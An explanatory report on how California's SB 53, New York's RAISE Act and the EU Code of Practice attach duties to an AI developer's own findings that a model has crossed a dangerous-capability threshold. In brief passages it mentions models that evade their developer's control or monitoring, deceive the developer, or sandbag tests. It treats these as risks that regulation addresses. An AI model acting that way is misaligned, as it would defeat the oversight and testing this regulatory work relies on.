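# Regulatory duties triggered by an AI developer's own findings of dangerous capability

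## What is a threshold finding, and which laws attach duties to one?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A large developer decides beforehand what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards. That level is a *capability threshold*, and the developer describes it and the safeguards in a document called a *frontier AI framework*. A *threshold finding* is the developer's internal conclusion that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that the developer cannot rule this out.

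Developers first wrote such frameworks voluntarily, so a threshold finding bound a company only to its own promises. Three sets of rules now add legal duties. The European Union's came first, when duties for developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, its main AI law, took effect in August 2025. A Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet them. The following month, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, became the first such law in the United States. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under all three, the developer writes its own thresholds and runs most of the tests, and its findings help determine what it must publish, report or fix.

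*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the reasoning behind the Californian version. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the job of checking their claims.

### From a test to a finding

A framework usually states a threshold in words. A biology threshold, for example, might be that the model gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a weapon that could kill many people. Nobody can test that directly without making a weapon, so testers use stand-ins. They divide the process into stages, such as planning, getting materials and laboratory work, and measure how much the model helps at each.

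The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) gives three examples of the tests the EU Code calls for. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and is cheap to run and easy to repeat. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and try to get dangerous help out of it. A human uplift study comes closest to the real concern. One group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Uplift studies are slow and need volunteers, which is a reason to run cheaper tests first and uplift studies only if the model does well.

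Every score depends on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A released model refuses many questions about weapons, so testing that version may measure its refusals rather than its knowledge. Serious elicitation starts from a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. Testers give it software tools and time, rework the prompts, perhaps train it further on similar tasks, and let it try many times. The number of attempts alone could greatly change what testers report. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts.

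Someone then has to judge what the scores mean. Suppose a model beats biology graduates on a benchmark about failed experiments and raises novices' success in a planning exercise from 30 to 45 per cent. If the framework doesn't define "substantial help" with a number, staff have to debate whether these results qualify, and whoever has the authority decides.

The developer may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not (a *below-threshold conclusion*). The developer may also conclude that it cannot rule out a crossing.

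That last answer comes up because success in a capability test proves that the model can do the task, but failure shows only that it did not do it with that much elicitation. Even 30 failures in 30 attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent. Cheap benchmarks are also better for ruling a danger out than for confirming it. If the model fails questions that any competent weapon-maker would find easy, and the elicitation was good, the developer can reasonably rule the danger out. If the model passes, it may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, and the developer cannot tell until it runs a harder test.

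Developers can also make a *precautionary classification*, in which they treat a model as if it had reached a threshold without concluding that it has. A company might do this because the release date is close and the uplift study is unfinished. Saying "We cannot rule it out" counts as a threshold finding because it describes the evidence about the model. A developer that says only "We are applying the stronger safeguards to be careful" leaves open what it believes about the model. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions precautionary classifications or "cannot rule out" findings. Both refer to the developer's assessments and their results, so how a doubtful case is treated depends heavily on how the developer has written its framework.

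### What an outsider can estimate and what only the developer knows

Laws on advanced AI need some fact that triggers their duties. One option is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Both state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and outsiders can estimate roughly whether a model reaches it. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Outsiders can check such an estimate against the hardware used, since 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second need about 58 days to reach 10^26.

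Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models had exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. These estimates are rough because the legal count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further rounds of training that follow the main run, and outsiders may know little about those. The states' other test, revenue, can also be hard for outsiders to check when a company is private. In SB 53, the California Legislature required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions that determine who falls under the law every year from 2027, with the aim of making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". SB 53 contains no similar instruction for capability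 thresholds.

A threshold finding is a different kind of trigger because the developer produces it. The developer writes the threshold, picks the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, and interprets the result. An outsider cannot calculate that result from public facts.

The two triggers also differ in what a company gives up to avoid them. To stay under 10^26 operations, a company has to train with less compute, which will probably give it a weaker model. It can avoid a threshold finding without changing its model, by testing less hard or by setting the threshold higher in the first place. The incentive problem arises because the duty depends on knowledge that the developer can choose not to acquire. This doesn't prove that developers behave this way, though testing was patchy before the duties began. CSET cited a review from mid-2025 or earlier in which fewer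 than half of the companies reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

The laws use findings as well as compute because compute is a poor measure of danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models of the time fell below the compute threshold, although a US government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable American models. That is evidence of weak safeguards more than of dangerous ability. Their stronger argument is that better training methods could produce more capable, riskier models with less compute. The three regimes therefore use compute, and in the states also revenue, to determine which companies they cover, and rely on the developer's own assessments to determine what a particular model requires.

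New York has begun to build a state-run centre at Binghamton University that will independently test advanced AI systems. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it might not learn of a finding about an unreleased model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre will also help the state review the safety frameworks companies submit.

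### Whom the three regimes cover

The state laws define two groups of developers. A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it, so the duties that depend on a threshold finding fall mainly on them. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's tests almost word for word.

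New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds the condition that a model must be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company headquartered elsewhere can still be covered, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains, and a business does not become a developer merely by buying an AI product.

The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the Act's strictest rules, regardless of the provider's revenue. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. According to CSET, GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already above it.

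| Regime | Whom it covers | Legal force | Regulator | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in group revenue | Binding statute with civil penalties | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same tests, for models with a link to New York | Binding statute with civil penalties | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | 1 January 2027 |
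| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Voluntary Code; the AI Act behind it is binding | The European Commission's AI Office | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025 |

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer owes the duties in the Act whether or not it signs. A developer that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. One that declines, as Meta said it would in July 2025, has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

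Illinois has passed SB 315, which imposes similar requirements, adds independent audits and takes effect at the start of 2027, The Paypers reports. Congress could displace the state duties, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress had not done so as of 29 November 2026. Federal attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year had come through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pending FRONTIER Act would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

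### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The state laws do not ask developers to look for every danger. Their thresholds concern abilities that could pose a *catastrophic risk*. Both statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

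- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes' cyberattack route covers attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that makes human hackers much more effective seems to fall outside it, even though a developer may well have a threshold for that ability. The statutes also exclude risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The comparison group in biological tests is therefore important, because a study that lets the control group search the internet measures what the model adds to public knowledge.

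*Systemic risk*, the European term, is broader and sets no minimum number of deaths. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

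The Code is more specific. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation, which is not on the states' list. They judge these risks against *systemic risk tiers*, measurable levels that they define in advance, and they also choose how much risk to accept. CSET sees value in committing to a level early because a company then cannot quietly relax it when a release is due. However, a company can still choose a lenient level at the start.

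### An invented case

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, had group revenue of $4 billion in 2026, and has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code. It is therefore a large frontier developer under both state laws, and its model's training compute is thirty times the EU's threshold. Its framework contains a biological-weapons threshold much like the one described above.

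On 1 March 2027 the company's own uplift study shows the model crossing that threshold, and the team responsible concludes that it has. Staff in California and at a New York office already use the model for programming and research. On that date, nobody outside the company has access to the model or knows the result, and nobody has come to harm. The company plans to release the model in the United States and the EU on 1 June 2027, 92 days after the finding.

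## What must a developer do after a finding in California and New York?

On 1 March 2027, the day of its finding, the San Francisco company in the invented case does not have to report to either state. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to tell anyone that a model has reached a capability threshold. Both laws set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but the result of an uplift study does not count as one. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer outside a test.

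A finding still has legal consequences, mostly through the developer's own framework. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. Section 1421 of New York's General Business Law does the same. If a company commits in its framework to certain safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, it breaks the law by failing to apply them. The finding may also reach outsiders through the public transparency report that the company must publish when it releases the model, and through the confidential summary that it must send to the state at intervals.

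### How a framework turns a finding into a duty

The California Legislature listed ten subjects that every framework must cover, and four of them determine most of what happens after a finding. The developer must describe how it:

- defines capability thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them;
- applies safeguards, which the statute calls mitigations, based on the results of those assessments;
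- reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The other six subjects are technical standards, outside testers, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), incident response and internal governance.

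The statute lets each developer decide what to include under each heading. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Two companies that make the same finding can therefore have different obligations.

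Suppose three companies each conclude that a model has crossed a biology threshold. Company A's framework bars release until an outside team has spent two weeks trying and failing to break the model's safeguards, so the company cannot lawfully release the model before then. Company B's framework commits it to safeguards in proportion to the risk. It must add some safeguards, but a court would struggle to find them too weak. Company C's framework requires only that senior executives review the results before any release, so the company can release the model the same day if they have finished their review.

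SB 53 also does not require the review before release to reach a particular conclusion. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards as part of its decision to release a model or use it extensively internally. A company that judged its own safeguards inadequate could still release the model unless its framework ruled that out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the law slightly more strictly, as requiring the framework to explain, before public release or extensive internal use, what assessments and safeguards the company has in place and why it believes they are adequate.

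Internal use also raises a timing problem. The review is part of the decision to use a model extensively, and neither state defines "extensively". Tests by a dozen researchers probably wouldn't count, while daily use by an engineering department that relies on the model probably would. If a company made that decision in January and its uplift study led to a threshold finding in March, neither statute expressly requires the company to reopen the decision, though its framework might.

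Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to detect when a company breaks its promises, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group was campaigning against a weak national law, but the statute supports its objection, because it gives no California agency the task of inspecting a developer's tests or confirming that the promised safeguards exist. Even *Trust but Verify*, which treats government verification as half of the law's design, concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

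### What the public learns at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer has to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card.

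The statutes do not define "results". Still, if an assessment concluded that the model had reached the biology threshold, or that the company could not rule this out, a summary that omitted this conclusion would hardly summarise the results. The company has more freedom over how much evidence to disclose, because it can report that the model reached the threshold without publishing the underlying scores. It has even more freedom over what to report if it classified the model as a precaution, because it may then truthfully say that it has not finished its assessment and has applied stronger safeguards in the meantime.

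The deadline depends on the release date, no matter when the company made the finding. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in March and releases the model in June has until June to publish its transparency report. If it never releases the model, it never has to publish one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged this gap, noting that transparency reports cover only released models, while the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

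Both statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. They exclude access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore send its model to an outside biosecurity laboratory for testing without publishing anything. Early access for a few paying customers counts as deployment, because the statutes set no minimum number of users and contain no exception for a limited release.

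A developer can leave some findings out of the report even after a release. The duty covers assessments that the developer conducted under its framework, so an engineer's unplanned experiment may fall outside it, however alarming the result. Neither statute expressly requires a new report when a later finding concerns a model that has not changed, for example if testers discover in September that a new way of prompting a model released in June takes it over the threshold. The developer's framework may still require it to add safeguards. The framework also describes how the developer decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

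Even with these limits, the transparency report must include at least a summary of what a large developer's own assessments of a released model found. Before SB 53, a developer could release a model and publish as little about its tests as it liked. The expert group whose report shaped the bill was thinking of the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

### What the state learns in confidence

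A large frontier developer must also give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law. The legislature said that releasing such information could threaten public safety. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. The committee lists the switch to confidential summaries among the changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

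SB 53 requires a developer to send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has made none has nothing to summarise and does not have to explain why. The developer's framework partly fills this gap, because it must describe how the developer assesses this risk, and the developer must comply with it. A developer that promises an assessment every quarter has to carry one out and send the state a summary, but one that promises an assessment "when circumstances warrant" may be able to go a year without making one.

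A threshold finding may also fall outside the summary because of its subject. The duty covers risk *resulting from internal use*, not everything the model could do in anyone's hands. Suppose a company's programmers use a model that has crossed a biology threshold. The company could argue that the summary need not include the finding, because programmers writing software create no risk of a biological attack and the danger would arise only if the company released the model or a thief stole it. The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, while the summary duty mentions only use. A more cautious company would include the finding, since a member of staff might misuse the model.

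Other findings fit the duty much better. If tests show that a model can evade its developer's monitoring, and the developer lets the model write and run code on the company's systems, the danger comes directly from internal use. An assessment of that danger would clearly belong in the summary, as would an assessment of whether a model with strong hacking skills might attack other networks while staff were using it.

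SB 53 provides for little follow-up after a developer sends an internal-use summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The office and the Attorney General may forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual public report covers only incidents. SB 53 gives the office no power to order stronger safeguards or delay a release in response to a summary.

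### Redactions and the five-year rule

A developer may remove information from its published documents when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as those concerns allow. In a biology section, for example, the developer might state that it has withheld the name of a pathogen and the steps of a laboratory procedure because they would help an attacker. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's rules are the same.

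The five-year rule covers only information that a developer redacts from a published document, so it is narrower than a general duty to keep test records. Raw scores, prompts and internal memos that never appeared in the document seem to fall outside it. Because the transparency report consists of summaries, a company can often leave a detail out without redacting anything. It then does not have to explain the omission or keep the information for five years. The permission to redact also covers only published documents, not the confidential internal-use summaries, though a company still decides how much detail to include in them.

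### Where New York goes further

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes California and New York as requiring identical frameworks and transparency reports. The ten subjects a framework must cover do match, since the New York State Senate copied them almost word for word, but the instruction introducing them differs. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an online encyclopedia article, treats the requirement for detail as going beyond California's law.

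How much this difference matters will depend on New York's regulator, since the Act does not take effect until January 2027. A statement that the company "takes a risk-based approach to biological threats" might pass in California, but in New York it would be hard to defend as a detailed account of how the company handles a model that has crossed its threshold. The difference could also affect companies' duties in California, because a company will probably publish one framework for both states, written to New York's standard, and SB 53 will then require it to comply with that more detailed document.

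New York also controls the timing of internal-use summaries more tightly. California lets the developer specify a reasonable schedule other than every three months. In New York, the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative, as the law firm Davis Polk also notes. The National Law Review reports that the department's current guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. The state should therefore receive the summary within 30 days if a developer assesses internal-use risk on the last day of a quarter, but may wait about 120 days if the assessment is on the first day.

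New York lets more officials see the summaries. DIGIT, the office that runs the scheme, may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the Act. SB 53 does not set out such a route to an enforcer. From 2028, DIGIT may also include in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this does not expose trade secrets or endanger the public.

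The two states differ most in the power to make rules. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but gives no agency a general power to add to developers' duties. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. California can publish guidance on what a good framework contains, and *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. A binding new duty would probably need another statute.

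Section 1429 of New York's law lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples, which include sending frameworks directly to DIGIT, are not exhaustive, so DIGIT could plausibly require developers to report a threshold finding within a set number of days. A developer might object that the legislature chose to make incidents reportable but not findings. DIGIT could answer that the statute expressly contemplates additional reports. A rule that forbade the release of a dangerous model would be harder to defend, because section 1429 mentions reporting and publication but not stopping a release.

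DIGIT is still new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Governor Kathy Hochul had raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. The office's registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit. Neither Infobae's nor the National Law Review's account of the preparations mentions a rule that would require developers to report a threshold finding in itself.

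Companies use the portal to file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. No other provision in either law forbids a company outright to run a model, and this one applies whether or not the model is dangerous.

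### The bans that legislators dropped

Both states considered bills under which a finding could have stopped a release. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and met a training compute threshold about the same as SB 53's. According to the committee's analysis, a developer would have had to assess before deployment whether its model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that "posed an unreasonable risk or could enable critical harm".

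The committee's paraphrase doesn't make clear whether the test was unreasonable risk or just the ability to enable critical harm. If the ability was enough, a threshold finding alone might have barred the release, whatever safeguards the company added. If the test was unreasonable risk, the company could have argued that good safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. Either way, a developer that found a dangerous ability would have had to meet a standard set by law, whereas under SB 53 it has to meet the standard in its own framework.

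SB 1047 also included ways to check the developer's answer. Outside auditors would have assessed compliance, the Attorney General could have requested unredacted records, and a new state board would have issued guidance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The Attorney General could also have sought a court order against a developer. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty when a developer violates its own framework.

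In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. SB 53 does not really address those objections, since it also selects models by their training compute and adds a revenue test. But it requires much less of the companies it covers than the vetoed bill did. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom conceded that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

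New York's legislature went further than California's, because the governor signed its ban into law before legislators removed it. The original RAISE text prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Wikiwand. Governor Hochul approved that text on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California more closely, according to Davis Polk. Legislators dropped the ban while negotiating those amendments. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, nine months before any of it was due to apply.

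The original RAISE text would also have required developers to document their testing procedures and results and keep those records in enough detail for regulators and auditors to review, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Developers would have written a safety and security protocol instead of a framework, published a redacted copy, and given the state the unredacted one on request. According to another summary on JD Supra, the original definition of "safety incident" included events that only increased the risk of critical harm. A threshold finding would have come closer to being reportable under that definition, though a test result mostly reveals a risk rather than increasing it.

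The final laws kept parts of the original RAISE Act. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes one view that the original act's protocol and the final laws' framework are similar in concept, but that the framework puts more weight on assessing and mitigating risk. A developer may therefore have to write more about its thresholds than it would have under the original act. If it finds that a model has crossed one, however, the company decides whether to release the model, within the limits of its own promises.

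### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all these duties. SB 53 ceases to apply only "to the extent" that federal law pre-empts it, so a partial federal law could remove some duties and leave others. If Congress took over incident reporting alone, for example, the framework and transparency-report duties would probably remain.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a contract with a defence agency forbade a developer to disclose certain test results, the developer could leave them out of its transparency report. The RAISE Act has no such exception, but it lets developers redact information to protect national security or comply with federal law.

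The pending FRONTIER Act would bar new risk-transparency obligations, which seem to include published frameworks and transparency reports. Whether the bill would apply to state laws already in force depends on its final wording and on whether Congress accepts the proposal to let stricter state laws stand. The executive branch's efforts to override state AI laws have a weaker legal basis. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can do so without Congress.

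If the state duties ended and Congress did not replace them, developers could keep their frameworks as company policy. After a threshold finding, a company in California or New York would then be bound only by its own promises, as it was before 2026, when neither state's frontier AI law enforced them. A federal version of SB 53 would keep the duty to comply with a framework, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that it would also extend the law's lack of verification to the whole country.

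### The invented case, March to June 2027

The San Francisco company's duties after 1 March depend on its framework. Suppose the framework commits the company, within 30 days of finding that a model has crossed the biology threshold, to tighten the security of the model's weights and limit internal access to staff who need it. Suppose it also bars release until the company has added safeguards against biological misuse and an outside team has tested them. The company files its California summaries every three months, counting from 1 January.

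| Date in 2027 | What the company must do | Who learns of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Begin the measures that its framework promises; no report to either state | Staff |
| 31 March | Finish tightening security and limiting internal access | Staff |
| 1 April | Send California its internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services, if the summary covers the finding |
| 30 April | Send New York its summary for January to March | DIGIT, if the summary covers the finding |
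| 1 June | Have tested safeguards in place and publish the transparency report | The public |

The states may not learn of the finding from the summaries of 1 April and 30 April. The company's staff use the model for programming and research, so a summary might discuss only whether the model could evade oversight or damage the company's systems. If the company has never assessed biological risk from that use, it can omit the finding from both summaries, and both states may first read of it on 1 June, when the public does. New York's next summary, for April to June, is due on 30 July.

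Both laws require the company to keep the promise that falls due on 31 March, but neither state has a routine way to find out whether it does. If the framework had contained only the promise about release, nothing would have been due in March, and the company could have let its staff keep using the model as before.

The date by which the company must publish depends on its release plan. If it gave the model to ten customers on 3 May, that would count as deployment, and the transparency report and the tested safeguards would both be due four weeks earlier. If it gave the model to outside evaluators on 3 May only to test the safeguards, the June date would not change. Postponing the release to December would also postpone the report, but the company would still send summaries to the two states each quarter. If the company shelved the model, neither law would require it to publish the finding.

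## What must a developer do after a finding under the EU Code of Practice?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it do harmful things), and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could cause. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

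The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more detailed. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, most of them with several numbered measures. Independent experts, including Samwald and Bengio, led the drafting groups, and the European Commission published the final text in July 2025.

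artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a non-binding way to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards come into effect. The law firm behind UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* says that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance, but this seems too strong, because the Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that keeps every commitment could still, in principle, be in breach of Article 55. One that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the law, but it would presumably have to show that it met Article 55 in some other way.

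### Who has signed, and what the others must do

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so it probably has little effect on many of the smaller signatories.

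Meta was not on the list. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also notes the absence of the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has said it will supervise such companies more strictly. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, infers from the requests sent in August 2026 that the EU's AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This isn't an official rule, but if he is right, a non-signatory like Meta would have to show that its own methods achieve roughly what the Code's measures would.

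A developer that has not signed the Code has not promised to keep a model off the market when its risk is unacceptable. The AI Office, and eventually the courts, would have to interpret the duty to mitigate systemic risk to decide whether it could bar such a developer from releasing a model found to have crossed a risk threshold.

### Tiers that the developer sets in advance

A signatory must first write a framework, much as a large developer must in California and New York. Under Measure 1.1, it must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the EU market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, under Measure 1.4.

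The framework must contain systemic risk tiers, which serve the same function as capability thresholds in the state laws. Measure 4.1 lets the signatory choose the tiers, subject to three conditions. The signatory must define each tier by what a model can do, although it may add other factors, such as the model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

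Signatories must use tiers for the Code's four specified risks, which include biological weapons and offensive cyber capability. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers do not suit that risk.

Tiers must be measurable, which rules out some of the vagueness that the state laws allow. A biology threshold of "substantial help" to a novice would need some way of measuring that help. A signatory might say that a model reaches the tier if novices who use it score at least 10 percentage points higher on a set planning exercise than novices who only search the internet. This would settle what the tier means, though staff could still argue about whether the exercise is realistic.

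The requirement to have an unreached tier matters most after a finding. Suppose a company's framework has one biology tier and its new model reaches that tier. The company must then add a higher one. Measure 1.3 requires it to record how and why it changed the framework, and the AI Office must receive the new version within five business days of approval. The AI Office could therefore learn of a threshold finding before the model is released, even though no measure requires the company to report the finding itself.

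The framework must also describe in general terms which safeguards the company would need at each tier. It must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached, which gives regulators some warning of a finding. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the company explains its assumptions.

### The tests

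A signatory must test the model throughout its life. Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points that the signatory sets in its framework. For example, the signatory might run them each time training has used a certain amount of compute, or before it gives more staff access to the model. If the results are worrying, it must assess the model more thoroughly. In any case, it must carry out a full assessment before it places the model on the market.

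For the full assessment, Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. These must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted. An appendix adds detail on the points where a company could most easily fall short:

- Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. If the company's own scenario involves a group that can retrain the model, testers have to retrain it too.
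- Testers must use techniques that reduce the risk of the model deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.
- Testers must have adequate access to the model, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- They need enough time, and the appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- They need enough computing power and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores artificially.

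After the tests, the company works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm (Measure 3.3) and estimates the harm's probability and severity (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

Developers can do less in some cases. Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's introductory part that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a weak model that fails an easy biology benchmark might not need an uplift study. The chapter also makes an exception for models that are similar to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed.

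### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Once it has the evidence, the signatory makes an *acceptance determination*, deciding whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead. Measure 4.1 covers the judgement about the risks, and Measure 4.2 covers what follows from it.

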